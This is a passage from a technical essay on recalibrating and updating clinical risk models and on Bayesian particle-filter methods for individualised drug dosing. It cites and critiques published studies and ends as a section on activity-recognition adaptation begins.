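To find the shift, an analyst fits a logistic regression to the local outcomes, fixing the coefficient of L at 1 and estimating only the intercept. To rescale, the analyst also estimates the coefficient of L, the slope b. A slope below 1 means that the original predictions were too extreme, which often happens when a model has overfitted its development data. A slope above 1 means that they were too close together. Neither correction changes how patients rank by risk as long as b is positive. Many papers call both the third and fourth updates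 "refitting".

The first two figures in the last column come from standard errors. When the outcome is rare, the standard error of the shift is about 1/√d, where d is the number of outcomes. With 50 outcomes it is 0.14, so the odds can be estimated to within about 30%. The standard error of the slope is about 1/(s√d), where s is the standard deviation of L among the patients. For a score that ranks patients moderately well, with s around 0.7, 100 outcomes are enough to estimate the slope to within about 0.3, and 200 to within 0.2. The figure of 20 per coefficient is a rule of thumb that Ogero, Ndiritu and colleagues (2023) cite in *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality*.

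Ogero and colleagues rescaled a pneumonia score from Malawi using data on 30,343 children admitted to 20 Kenyan hospitals between 2014 and 2018, of whom 2,458 died. Before the correction, the children's actual odds of dying were about 2.2 times the predicted odds. When the team tested the corrected score on children admitted to the same hospitals from 2019 to 2021, the actual odds were still about 14% higher than predicted, and the calibration slope was 1.08. Ogero and colleagues concluded that the score fell short of perfect calibration, but this is a harsh standard, since the correction had removed most of the error. The remaining error probably reflects a change in the patients, as the share with severely low blood oxygen rose from 13% to 24% between the two periods. A larger updating sample from the earlier years would not have corrected for that change.

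### One patient under four versions of a model

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity*, tested European scores on 1,085 lung cancer patients who had surgery at a hospital in Beijing. One score, Eurolung1, predicts heart and lung complications after part of a lung is removed. The original version ranked the Beijing patients moderately well, with an AUC of 0.694, but failed a calibration test, so the team updated it in three ways.

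Take a man of 60 who has keyhole surgery and no other illness that the score counts. His surgeons expect that after the operation he will be able to breathe out, in one second, 70% of the volume that is normal for someone like him. The original model adds 0.026 per year of age and 0.497 for being male, and subtracts 0.015 per percentage point of lung function:

−2.465 + 0.026 × 60 + 0.497 − 0.015 × 70 = −1.458

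This is a risk of 18.9%. The next table gives his risk under each version and the risk of an otherwise identical man whose surgeons open the chest.

| Version | Intercept | Keyhole surgery | Open surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2.465 | 18.9% | 27.7% |
| Intercept shifted | −3.119 | 10.8% | 16.6% |
| Intercept and slope | −3.412 | 11.4% | 20.1% |
| Coefficients re-estimated | −1.914 | 12.5% | 5.4% |

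Shifting the intercept accounts for most of the change in the first man's predicted risk. It lowers everyone's log-odds by 0.654, which roughly halves the odds. Estimated from 91 complications, his corrected risk has a 95% interval of about 9% to 13%. The slope of 1.34 changes his risk by less than a percentage point. A rough calculation puts the slope's standard error between 0.2 and 0.3, so the data from these patients aren't clear evidence that the model needed rescaling.

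The re-estimated coefficients give the second man a lower risk than the first, as if open surgery made complications less likely. Only 25 of the Beijing patients had open surgery, compared with about three quarters of the patients in the European registry. Probably only one or two of those 25 had complications, so the new coefficient for open surgery, −0.917, is mostly noise. The coefficient for chronic kidney disease rose tenfold based on five patients. Re-estimation raised the AUC only to 0.703, and Huang and colleagues appear to have measured it on the same patients they used to fit the coefficients, which makes the larger update look better than it is.

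Bayesian updating averages the old coefficient and the local estimate, with weights set in the same way as for small benchmark topics. Suppose the effect of open surgery varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the local estimate has a standard error of 1, which is plausible with one or two complications. The local estimate then gets a weight of 0.3²/(0.3² + 1²), or 8%, and the coefficient falls from 0.497 to 0.38, so open surgery still raises the predicted risk.

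Updating a model can't fix a disagreement about what counts as an outcome. Another 94 of the Beijing patients had a build-up of fluid around the lung, which the European definition leaves out. When Huang and colleagues counted these cases as complications, the complication rate rose from 8% to 17%. The original model predicted about 15% on average, so under the wider definition its predictions were slightly too low instead of far too high. A hospital that shifts the intercept without checking the definition could move every risk in the wrong direction.

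### How often to update, and how much

After the first correction, a hospital can keep updating as new outcomes arrive. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, retrospectively tested regular updates to a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They fitted the model to 2,853 US patients from 2007 to 2009 and applied it to 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015, during which the death rate fell from 18% to 13%. They used the newest patients for each update and tested the updated model on the next quarter's patients.

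They compared five strategies: never updating, shifting the intercept, rescaling, re-estimating all 15 parameters, and a procedure that used statistical tests to choose among these options at each update. With quarterly updates, shifting and rescaling both reduced the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, from 0.118 to 0.113. Re-estimation left it at 0.118. The testing procedure reached 0.116, and it chose re-estimation in 5 of its 12 updates, which probably explains why it did worse than shifting or rescaling.

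The range of achievable scores was narrow, so these differences are larger than they look. Predicting the average risk of 13.2% for every patient would have scored 0.115, though nobody could have known that average in advance. The model without updates scored worse than that, and the recalibrated models scored slightly better.

Re-estimation failed because a quarter had only about 60 deaths, or four per parameter. The calibration slope on the next patients shows how much it improved with more data:

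| Update interval | Deaths per update | Deaths per parameter | Slope after re-estimation | Slope after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 60 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 2 quarters | 121 | 8 | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| 4 quarters | 242 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 8 quarters | 483 | 32 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

A slope of 0.02 means that almost none of the differences the model predicted between patients were real. Longer intervals between updates provide more data but also leave the model out of date for longer, so the last rows mix two effects. When Schnellinger and colleagues updated every quarter using the last eight quarters of data, the slope after re-estimation rose to 0.76, still below the 0.92 that rescaling achieved with the same data. For a model that ranks patients this weakly (an AUC of about 0.6), even 30 deaths per parameter may be too few.

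Levy and colleagues checked the calibration of their COVID-19 score on the latest 2,000 patients, moving this window forward by 500 patients at a time. They updated the score only when the average gap between predicted and observed probabilities exceeded 3 percentage points. Over the whole period, shifting the intercept reduced the gap from 11.9 points to 2.1, rescaling reduced it to 1.6, and re-estimation reduced it to 1.4. The results were similar for two other kinds of model. For one of these, built from decision trees, the team preferred to shift only the intercept.

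Re-estimation worked here because the conditions were much easier, with about 220 deaths on average in a window of 2,000 patients and only a handful of predictors in the score. The team still chose rescaling for its own score because rescaling needs fewer patients and has fewer settings to tune. Northwell staff used the original calculator for triage and planning, but Levy and colleagues tested the automatic updates on past records. The study therefore doesn't show how clinicians would react to a score whose probabilities change every few weeks.

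Levy and colleagues also waited 28 days before using a patient's outcome, as a live system would have to. They found that ignoring this delay made the updates look better than they would have been in practice. Schnellinger and colleagues did not allow for such a delay. They used one-year survival after transplants in one quarter to correct predictions for patients in the next quarter, nine months or more before anyone could have known those outcomes.

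### When Bayesian updating beats refitting

Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, compared Bayesian updating with refitting and intercept shifts for models that predict how long patients survive. Each quarter, their Bayesian method used the previous quarter's coefficients as the prior mean. It based the prior variance on the uncertainty about those coefficients, slightly enlarged so that old data gradually lost influence. They gave any new predictor a vague prior. In their simulations, they fitted the original model to data from 10,000 people and generated 600 datasets for each of six scenarios.

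The Bayesian method had its clearest advantage in a scenario where a new treatment reached older people and people with a certain illness first. When each month brought 1,000 new patients with at most three months of follow-up, very few people with both the illness and the treatment had events. Refitting therefore succeeded in only 5% of the datasets in the first quarter with the treatment, 25% in the second and 32% in the third. When it failed, the analysts kept the previous model. A calibration intercept of 0 is ideal, and a negative one means that the model predicts too many deaths. After the treatment arrived, the calibration intercepts ranged from −0.45 to −0.85 for the refitting strategy and from −0.18 to −0.55 for shifting the model's intercept, while those for Bayesian updating stayed within 0.04 of zero.

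The Bayesian method did better because it took the effects of age and the other predictors largely from the prior and had to estimate only the effect of the treatment, while a refit had to estimate everything from one quarter's data. When the simulation supplied 10,000 people each quarter, refitting ranked patients as well as the Bayesian method did. When nothing had changed since the original model was built, all the updates made calibration slightly worse because they could only add noise.

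Tanner and colleagues then applied the methods to the risk of catching COVID-19 and dying of it, using the records of a million adults in the UK. They fitted the original model to the first wave, from January to April 2020, and updated it every three months. The calibration intercepts for the next three months were:

| Forecast period | No update | Intercept shift | Refitting | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
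| August to October 2020 | −2.12 | −0.79 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| November 2020 to January 2021 | 0.56 | 3.16 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| February to April 2021 | −0.49 | −0.66 | −1.10 | −1.12 |

The value of 3.16 means that there were roughly 24 times as many deaths as predicted. The analysts had shifted the intercept to match the quiet months from August to October, then used the shifted model to predict deaths in the winter wave. The other two methods probably did much better because they could include the number of recent cases in each region as a new predictor, which an intercept shift can't. In the last period, all three updated models predicted too many deaths, and the original model was the closest. That was probably luck, because the first-wave death rate happened to be closer than the winter rate to the death rate in the last period.

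No method was best at ranking patients in every period either. After the first update, the Bayesian model's C-index, a version of AUC for survival times, was only 0.76, compared with 0.92 or 0.93 for the others. Tanner and colleagues attribute this mainly to the prior, which came from a model that let the death rate vary over the follow-up period. Their Bayesian version assumed a constant rate, so the old coefficients did not mean quite the same thing in the new model.

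In Levy and colleagues' comparison, Bayesian updating of a logistic model left an average gap of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for simple rescaling. With a couple of hundred deaths and no new predictors, rescaling does at least as well as Bayesian updating and is much easier to explain to clinicians. The Bayesian method has a clear advantage when there are few local outcomes and some effects are new.

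### Combining local patients with patients from elsewhere

A hospital with access to other hospitals' records can also use them when it first develops a model. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 2,592 simulated scenarios, with 200 datasets for each. The scenarios varied in the number of patients, the share from the target hospital, and how that hospital differed from the others in patient mix, event rate and the effects of the predictors.

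A model that used only local patients nearly always performed worst. At the smallest sample sizes, adding outside data raised the AUC by 0.03 to 0.04. With four times as many patients, enough for the local data alone to meet a published minimum for developing a model, the gain was less than 0.01.

The best way to use the outside data depended on how the hospitals differed. When only the event rate differed, fitting a model to the outside data and shifting its intercept worked well. When a predictor had a different effect in the target hospital, the typical calibration slope of such models fell to between 0.75 and 0.81. Rescaling brought the slope back to about 1 on average, but it varied a lot between simulated datasets. With all three kinds of difference present, 95% of the slopes after rescaling a model built on outside data fell between 0.74 and 1.29, and a hospital with only one dataset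 could end up anywhere in that range.

Elayan and colleagues recommend a third method, which some of them had introduced earlier. It uses each outside patient's characteristics to estimate how likely the patient is to have come from the target hospital, gives similar patients more weight when fitting the model, and then corrects the intercept. In the scenario with all three differences, the gain was modest. The method's typical slope was 0.81, compared with about 0.75 for an intercept shift, and it varied less than the slope after rescaling. Weighting by patient characteristics corrects for a different mix of patients, but it can't detect whether age has a different effect in the target hospital. When the simulated hospitals had almost no similar patients, the method gave the outside data no weight, and the result was as poor as with local data alone. The study did not test Bayesian updating,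 which seems well suited to this problem.

The ranking was the same in a real example, where the models predicted cardiac arrest within 90 days of discharge. The target was a heart clinic in Lund, Sweden, with 6,718 patients, and the outside data came from 159,903 patients at other Swedish centres. The local model was again the worst. Swedish centres follow common guidelines and treat similar patients, so outside data may help less where hospitals differ more.

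### Updating after every patient, with a guarantee

Frequent updates carry a risk of their own, because a run of unusual patients can make a good model worse. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, limit this risk with a method that can update after each patient. It treats the original model as a black box that supplies a log-odds score L, and puts a correction around it:

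p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ₀ − θ₁L))

Here θ₀ and θ₁ are the intercept and slope from before. The method proceeds as follows.

1. Choose a normal prior for θ₀ and θ₁, centred on the correction in use at the start. If the original model is well calibrated, this means θ₀ = 0 and θ₁ = 1.
2. When a patient arrives, compute p for the possible values of θ₀ and θ₁ and average over their current distribution. This average is the patient's predicted risk.
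3. When the outcome is known, multiply the distribution by the likelihood of that outcome and approximate the result with a new normal distribution.
4. Use this distribution for the next patient.

The guarantee concerns the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Feng and colleagues prove that over T patients, the total log loss of the updated model exceeds that of the original by at most

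(d/2) × log(1 + K × T/d)

where d is the number of parameters in the correction, and K depends on the width of the prior and the scale of the inputs. With two parameters, 500 patients and K = 1, the limit is 5.5 in total, or 0.011 per patient. In one of their simulations the original model had an average loss of 0.58, so updating could have made it at most about 2% worse. With 5,000 patients the limit per patient falls to 0.0016. A narrower prior, which counts for more patients, tightens the limit but slows down useful corrections. In most of their experiments, the team chose the prior so that the possible harm was at most 5% of the original loss.

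The bound holds for any sequence of patients, even one chosen to make the method perform badly, and it doesn't require the logistic correction to be the right one. A second result limits how much worse the method can do than the best correction chosen in hindsight. That limit grows if the best correction keeps changing, so Feng and colleagues also offer a version in which θ₀ and θ₁ can change over time, though its guarantee against harm is weaker.

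They tested both versions on 108,002 hospital admissions in San Francisco between 2012 and 2020, with a model that predicts a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Diagnoses became less common, so the original model increasingly overestimated risk. The basic method reduced an index of calibration error (0 is perfect) from 1.53 to 0.69, and the version with changing parameters reduced it to 0.45. The AUC hardly moved from 0.904, but it rose to about 0.925 when the correction also included the score of a second model that the team kept refitting to all the data. On its own, the second model ranked patients equally well but was less well calibrated and came with no guarantee.

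The guarantee applies to the average over all patients and the whole period. The updated model can still be worse than the original for a while, especially early on, or for a particular group throughout. In a simulation with two groups, a correction that ignored group membership reduced the calibration error in both, but the error remained more than three times as large in the smaller group. To get the guarantee for each group, a hospital would have to run separate corrections, each based on fewer patients. The limit also grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so it guarantees little for corrections with many variables. And since the comparison is with the original model, if that model has become useless, the updated one could meet the guarantee and still be useless.

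The guarantee also assumes that the recorded outcomes show what the model was supposed to predict. This assumption fails when clinicians act on the predictions. Suppose a score correctly gives a group of patients a 40% risk of a dangerous infection, and staff respond with early treatment that prevents half of the infections. The records then show a rate of 20%, and recalibration would lower the predicted risk to match. If staff stopped giving these patients early treatment because of the lower score, the rate would return to 40%. Feng and colleagues suggest withholding the predictions for a random subset of patients, or using causal methods to estimate what would have happened without them, and acknowledge that both are difficult.

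## Choosing a drug dose for a new patient with a particle filter

A doctor treating a serious infection may have to set the next antibiotic dose after a single blood test, whereas a hospital can wait for 50 outcomes before it corrects a risk score. Model-informed precision dosing combines that test with a mathematical model of how the drug behaves in patients generally. The patient corresponds to the new customer in the failure example, and the population prediction comes from clinical trials. The models are too complicated to update with a one-line formula, so some researchers use particle filters. A few also use each patient's results to improve the starting prediction for the next patient.

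### From a trial to one patient's blood test

After an injection, the simplest drug models give the concentration in the blood as

C(t) = D/V × exp(−CL × t/V)

Here D is the dose, V is the volume in which the drug spreads, and t is the time since the injection. The clearance, CL, is the volume of blood from which the body removes the drug each hour. *Hierarchical Bayesian estimation for continual learning during model-informed precision dosing* (Thoma, Hartung and colleagues, 2025) used this model with a dose of 100 micromoles and a volume of 20 litres, so the concentration starts at 5 micromoles per litre. After 11 hours it is 0.32 in a patient with a clearance of 5 litres per hour and 1.66 in a patient with a clearance of 2. With repeated doses, the second patient needs 40% as much drug as the first to keep the same average concentration.

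A trial shows the typical clearance and how much it varies between patients. Weight, age and kidney function narrow the range for a new patient, and a blood test narrows it further. *The Significance of Bayesian Pharmacokinetics in Dosing for Critically Ill Patients* (Alnezary, Almutairi and colleagues, 2023) explains how this works for the antibiotic vancomycin. Conventionally, calculating a patient's exposure takes two blood samples, one after the third dose and one before the fourth, when concentrations have settled into a regular pattern. The Bayesian calculation needs one sample from the first 24 to 48 hours, because the population model supplies the missing information. In a study of 124 patients that the paper cites, 88% of the measured concentrations were usable for the Bayesian calculation, compared with 48% for the conventional one.

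### Why there is no simple formula

The beta-binomial update is simple because multiplying a beta prior by the likelihood gives another beta distribution. Clearance is always positive and has a skewed distribution, so analysts usually assume that its logarithm, θ, is normally distributed. In the model above, the logarithm of the measured concentration varies around

log(D/V) − e^θ × t/V

Because this contains e^θ, the prior times the likelihood is not a normal distribution or any other standard one. The analyst has to use numerical methods to find the constant that makes it integrate to 1.

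A fine grid of candidate values is enough for a model with one unknown, but realistic models have more. Maier (2021), in *Bayesian data assimilation and reinforcement learning for model-informed precision dosing in oncology*, studied paclitaxel, a cancer drug that lowers the number of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacterial infections. The standard model follows these cells from the bone marrow through three stages of maturation into the blood, where a low count speeds up production in the marrow. Doctors measure only the cells in the blood. Each patient's baseline count, maturation time and sensitivity to the drug are unknown, and testing each combination of values means solving a set of differential equations. A grid with 100 values for each unknown would mean solving them a million times, mostly for combinations that the trial data already make improbable.

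Bedside software usually avoids the problem by finding only the most probable set of parameter values, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. But the most probable parameters need not give the most probable outcome, as Maier, Hartung and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bayesian Data Assimilation to Support Informed Decision Making in Individualized Chemotherapy*. A single estimate also doesn't give the probability that a dose will be ineffective or dangerous, which requires an approximation to the whole posterior.

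### The particle filter step by step

A particle filter approximates the posterior with a set of candidate values called particles. For a patient, each particle is one complete set of parameters. The version for fixed parameters has six steps.

1. Draw. Take N particles at random from the population distribution and give each a weight of 1/N.
2. Weight. When a measurement arrives, compute how probable it is under each particle, and multiply the particle's weight by that probability.
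3. Normalise. Divide every weight by the total so that the weights sum to 1. This division replaces the difficult integral.
4. Check the effective sample size. This is 1/(w₁² + … + w_N²), where the w's are the weights. It equals N when all weights are the same and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. If it is above a threshold, return to step 2 for the next measurement. Dhayalkar (2025), in *Particle Filter Made Simple*, gives N/2 as a common choice of threshold.
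5. Resample. If it is below the threshold, draw N new particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probabilities equal to their weights. Then reset every weight to 1/N.
6. Rejuvenate. Move the copies slightly so that they are no longer identical, and return to step 2.

In the failure example, suppose five particles represent failure rates of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and the customer's first task fails and the next two succeed. A failure multiplies each particle's weight by its failure rate, and a success multiplies the weight by one minus that rate.

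| Failure rate | Starting weight | After the failure | After one success | After two successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 2.6% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 2% | 20% | 5.3% | 6.0% | 6.8% |
| 5% | 20% | 13.2% | 14.5% | 15.9% |
| 10% | 20% | 26.3% | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| 20% | 20% | 52.6% | 48.9% | 45.2% |
| Expected failure rate | 7.6% | 13.9% | 13.4% | 12.9% |
| Effective sample size | 5 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

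A beta prior with the same mean and variance would give 12.3% after the three tasks, so even five particles come close here. A MAP estimate would be 20%, the rate of the particle with the largest weight, although the other four particles together are more probable. The effective sample size falls from 5 to about 3.2. It drops most after the failure, then recovers a little because the successes shift weight back to the lower rates.

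With five particles, the N/2 threshold is 2.5, so the filter has not yet resampled. If the fourth task failed, the expected rate would rise to 16.6% and the effective sample size would fall to 1.8, triggering resampling. This would produce three or four copies of the 20% particle on average, and the 5% particle would disappear in 73% of draws.

### How fixed parameters exhaust the particles

Resampling copies existing values and never creates new ones. When a particle filter tracks a moving robot, uncertainty about the robot's movement spreads the particles out at every step, which supplies new values. A patient's clearance does not change this way, so each round of resampling can only reduce the number of distinct values. In the failure example, if the true rate were 30%, no amount of data could raise the estimate above 20%.

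Starting with more particles only delays the problem. Suppose the distributions are normal and the data shrink one parameter's standard deviation to a tenth of its original value. Then 1,000 particles from the prior would have an effective sample size of about 141 for an average patient and about 20 for a patient two standard deviations from the population mean. If the data narrowed three independent parameters by the same factor, the effective sample size would be about 3, even for an average patient.

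A simple fix is to add a small random amount to each particle. Krengel, Hauth and colleagues (2013), in *A continuous-time adaptive particle filter for estimations under measurement time uncertainties*, used a version of this to estimate how the amino acid leucine moves through the body. They let the parameters drift slightly over time even though the biological model treats them as constants. This supplies new values but also changes the answer, because the filter now gives less weight to old measurements. That is useful if the quantity being estimated really does drift. But if the noise added after every measurement has a standard deviation one tenth that of the measurement error, the estimate never becomes more precise than about ten measurements would make it.

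A Metropolis move also proposes a new value near the old one, but it checks the proposal against the data. It scores each value by multiplying its prior by the likelihood of all the measurements so far. If the new value scores higher, the particle moves there. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new score to the old. In the failure example with the matching beta prior, the filter would always accept a proposed move from 20% to 10% after the first three tasks, but would accept the reverse move only about two times in five. As Maier explains, these moves leave the posterior unchanged, so they add variety without losing information from earlier measurements.

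The drawback is that the filter has to keep all the earlier measurements and, for every proposal, solve the patient's equations again from the first dose. With a large drug model and frequent measurements, this can remove much of the speed advantage of processing the data one measurement at a time. The extra computation is trivial for a failure rate, because the likelihood depends only on two counts.

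### From particles to a dose

To compare doses, the computer simulates each one with every particle and adds up the weights of the particles that lead to a given outcome. Maier, de Wiljes and colleagues (2021), in *A continued learning approach for model-informed precision dosing*, chose the paclitaxel dose that minimises

2/3 × P(grade 4) + 1/3 × P(grade 0)

Grade 4 is a life-threatening shortage of neutrophils. Grade 0 is no shortage, which earlier studies associated with shorter survival, probably because the dose was too low to fight the cancer well. Suppose the full dose has a 15% chance of grade 4 and a 10% chance of grade 0, while a reduced dose has a 5% chance of grade 4 and a 24% chance of grade 0. The full dose scores 0.133 and the reduced dose scores 0.113, so this rule selects the reduced dose. A MAP estimate might be grade 2 for both doses, which would leave no reason to choose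 between them.

Most of the evidence for this approach comes from simulations, and the simpler MAP version has had mixed results in hospitals. Kucukyildiz, Kasikci and colleagues (2026), in *Model-informed precision dosing of vancomycin and amikacin in critically ill neonates*, compared 30 newborns on standard dosing with 31 later newborns whose doctors used a commercial MAP tool. For vancomycin, 5 of 30 newborns reached the target exposure with the tool, compared with 1 of 26 before. For amikacin, another antibiotic, 10 of 27 reached it with the tool, compared with 5 of 26 before. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the team found no improvement in clinical outcomes.

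The same software also calculated the exposures in both groups, mostly from one blood level per newborn, so the accuracy of these figures depends on its population models. Even after the software updated its estimate using a newborn's vancomycin level, the fitted value differed from that same level by 5.5 mg/L on average. This error is large relative to the usual target range of 10 to 15 mg/L, and it suggests that the population models did not suit these patients well.

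### When clinic patients differ from trial patients

Trials usually exclude some of the patients doctors later treat, such as those who have several illnesses or take other drugs. Maier and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating paclitaxel treatment for 1,000 patients over six cycles, with two blood counts per cycle. When the dosing model matched the simulated patients, precision dosing clearly reduced both grade 4 and grade 0 outcomes compared with standard dosing. When the patients' parameters followed a different distribution from the model's, precision dosing did no better than standard dosing.

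In a third scenario, the drug gradually exhausted the bone marrow, which the dosing model did not include. The model underestimated the drug's effect, so its recommended doses were too high. In cycles 2 to 4, precision dosing caused more grade 4 shortages than the standard rule of starting with a fixed dose and cutting it by 20% after a grade 4 result. In later cycles, the patients' own measurements corrected much of the error, but some treatments end too soon for that. *Evaluating and Improving Neonatal Gentamicin Pharmacokinetic Models*, a study of 475 newborns at nine US sites, notes that most courses of this antibiotic last less than 48 hours, so the starting prediction matters most.

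A better starting prediction requires learning the population distribution from the clinic's own patients. Maier and colleagues ran a particle filter for each patient, then used the particles in a second calculation to update the population's typical values and spread. The raw blood counts never had to leave the hospital. After 100 simulated patients with blood counts every third day, the estimated typical values had moved close to the true ones. With weekly counts they moved only part of the way, and with two counts per three-week cycle there was too little data to correct the population distribution.

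Learning across patients also caused an error when the model left out bone marrow exhaustion. The filter's noise let the parameters drift, so the exhaustion appeared as a steady increase in each patient's estimated sensitivity to the drug. This helped that patient in later cycles, but the population update used the estimate from the end of treatment, when it was highest, so the next patient's first dose was often too low. With weekly counts, learning across patients still greatly reduced grade 4 shortages in all cycles, but led to more grade 0 outcomes in the first cycle.

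### Nested particle filters

The 2021 population calculation assumed that the posterior for the population values had a particular mathematical form. Thoma and colleagues, from the same group at the University of Potsdam, replaced this assumption with a second layer of particles. Each outer particle is a candidate population, described by a mean and a variance for log-clearance, and each inner particle is a candidate patient from one of those populations. This nested particle filter works as follows for each new patient.

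1. For each outer particle, draw a set of inner particles from the population that it describes.
2. Compute how probable the patient's measurements are under each inner particle.
3. Average these probabilities within each set. The average shows how well that candidate population predicted the patient.
4. Multiply each outer particle's weight by its average, and normalise.
5. Check the effective sample size of the outer particles, and resample and rejuvenate them if it is too low.

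Suppose there are two equally probable populations of customers, A and B, and a new customer again has one failure followed by two successes.

| Failure rate | Share of customers in A | Share of customers in B | Probability of the three results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 20% | 0.019 |
| 5% | 40% | 40% | 0.045 |
| 20% | 10% | 40% | 0.128 |

The customer's results on the three tasks have an average probability of 0.040 in population A and 0.073 in population B, so the weight of B rises from 50% to 64%. The expected failure rate for the next customer, who has no results yet, rises from 7.7% to 8.5%. This change is small, as it should be after only three tasks from one customer, because either population could easily have produced these results.

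With 1,000 outer particles and 1,000 inner particles for each, the filter needs a million evaluations of the drug model per patient. Thoma and colleagues therefore introduced a cheaper variant, the single inner nested particle filter. It draws only one set of inner particles, from a reference population that summarises the outer ones. To evaluate another population, it multiplies the probability of the measurements under each inner particle θ by the importance ratio

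p(θ | candidate population) / p(θ | reference population)

In the customer example, the reference population could contain the three failure rates in shares of a third each. The 20% rate makes up 10% of A and 40% of B, so its importance ratios are 0.3 and 1.2. Using the ratios for all three rates gives the same averages as before, 0.040 and 0.073. But the filter computes the probability of the results only once for each rate and uses it for both populations.

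This works only if the reference set has enough particles wherever any plausible population has much of its probability. Otherwise a few particles get very large ratios, which makes the averages unreliable. Thoma and colleagues used the median of the outer particles as the reference. They suggest a wider reference population for more complex models.

### Accuracy and run time in the 2025 study

Thoma and colleagues compared three sequential methods with a reference algorithm on simulated patients. The prior for typical clearance was centred on 5 litres per hour, as if it came from a trial, but the clinic patients had a median clearance of 2. The simulations used 20 or 100 patients, each with either two blood samples, at 0 and 1 hour, or seven samples over 47 hours. The reference algorithm, a type of Metropolis algorithm, repeatedly proposes new population values and checks them against all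 patients' data.

The two-sample scenarios are hard because the samples, taken at time 0 and after one hour, give little information about clearance. The concentration at time 0 is D/V whatever the clearance, and V was assumed to be known, so the first sample gives no information about clearance. After one hour, the typical clinic patient's concentration is only 16% higher than the typical trial patient's. After 11 hours it is about five times as high, so one later sample would probably have been more useful than both of these.

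The reference's 80% regions contained the true population values in all four scenarios and were wider when the data were sparser. The two nested filters gave very similar results, agreeing with the reference when the data were rich but becoming overconfident when they were sparser. The older 2021 method was accurate only with 100 patients and seven samples each. In the other scenarios it was overconfident and even biased. Sparse data should produce a wide posterior rather than a narrow one in the wrong place, so the 2021 method failed with few measurements at least partly because of its algorithm.

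The methods differed far more in run time, shown here in seconds:

| Method | 20 patients, 2 samples | 20 patients, 7 samples | 100 patients, 2 samples | 100 patients, 7 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference algorithm | 1,268 | 1,190 | 5,581 | not given |
| Nested particle filter | 1,590 | 1,635 | 7,904 | 8,183 |
| Single inner variant | 4 | 4 | 20 | 21 |
| 2021 method | 82 | 84 | 422 | 419 |

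The single inner variant was about 300 times faster than the reference and 400 times faster than the full nested filter. Its advantage over the reference would be larger in practice, because a clinic needs an updated forecast after every patient. The sequential methods update the forecast as they go, but the reference must reprocess all earlier patients each time. At the speeds in the table, rerunning the reference after each of 100 patients would take more than three days.

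The accuracy results are uncertain, partly because the reference estimated each patient's likelihood from only 25 random draws and used a modification that converged faster in preliminary tests but has no proof of being unbiased. The reported coverage is also hard to reconcile with the published prior. That prior has an average between-patient variance of 0.3 for log-clearance, with the weight of about 18 patients, while the true variance was 0.1. Even if 20 patients' clearances were known exactly, the updated variance would be about 0.22, and a correct 80% region should not reach 0.1. Either the published prior differs from the one used in the experiments or the reference was inaccurate. If the reference's regions were too wide, the filters may be less overconfident than they appear.

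The filters ran without rejuvenation, so resampling could not create values missing from the initial particles. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 draws from the printed prior have a variance of 0.1 or less, so a set of 1,000 outer particles would rarely contain one. Thoma and colleagues suggest rejuvenation as a possible remedy for the remaining errors.

The paper's formula for the effective sample size also needs correcting before anyone implements the method, though the error is probably only a misprint. The formula is the sum of the squared weights, but the usual definition is the reciprocal of that sum. With 1,000 equal weights, the printed formula gives 0.001 instead of 1,000, and it rises to 1 when one particle has all the weight. The algorithm resamples when the value falls below a threshold, so with the printed formula it would resample when the weights were most even and stop resampling when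 a few particles had nearly all the weight.

### Why drug dosing is a favourable case

Precision dosing works with so few measurements because the equations come from physiology. Once a blood sample has narrowed the estimate of a patient's clearance, the same equations predict the concentration at any later time and after any other dose. Most AI systems have no comparable equations. A customer's failure rate on routine requests does not determine the rate on difficult ones, so an analyst has to use other customers' results to estimate how the two are related.

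The patient's parameters also have to stay constant from the first measurement to the end of the forecast. Thoma and colleagues assumed this for the 47 hours after a single dose, which is reasonable for a stable patient. The assumption is much less safe in intensive care. Alnezary and colleagues describe how fluids given for shock increase the volume in which a drug spreads, while kidney injury slows its removal and stronger blood flow through the kidneys speeds it up. The usual blood marker of kidney function lags behind these changes. In patients on continuous dialysis, drug removal can fluctuate over short intervals, according to *From Intelligent Operating Room to Smart ICU* (2026). A patient's clearance may therefore have changed since yesterday's blood test.

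Some dosing models allow for part of this variation. In the paclitaxel model that Maier used, two of the parameters that govern the drug's concentration are multiplied by e^(η + κ), where η is the patient's lasting difference from the typical value and κ is a new random deviation in each treatment cycle. Earlier cycles help estimate η but provide no information about the next κ. If κ has a standard deviation of 0.2, the parameter's value in the next cycle remains uncertain by about 20%, however many earlier cycles the doctor has observed.

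## Deciding whether an activity recogniser needs labels from a new wearer

Adapting an AI system to a new user takes time because someone has to label each example. In *HB-PVI*, Olayinka (2026) studied whether this is worth doing for a neural network that recognises everyday activities from motion sensors. The network already works for most people whose data it was not trained on, so the question was whether a few labels from a new wearer would improve it enough to justify collecting them.

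The recordings come from 47 people who wore smartphones on the wrist and in a pocket. The network takes a 60-second window of sensor data and estimates which of nine activities the person is doing, including several at once. Olayinka held out each person in turn, trained the network on other people, and treated the held-out person as a new wearer. Labels for that person's first ten windows could be bought at a price per label, and later windows were used to test the result. The purchases were hypothetical because all the labels already existed.

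The study measures accuracy with F1, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × correct detections / (2 × correct detections + false alarms + missed activities)

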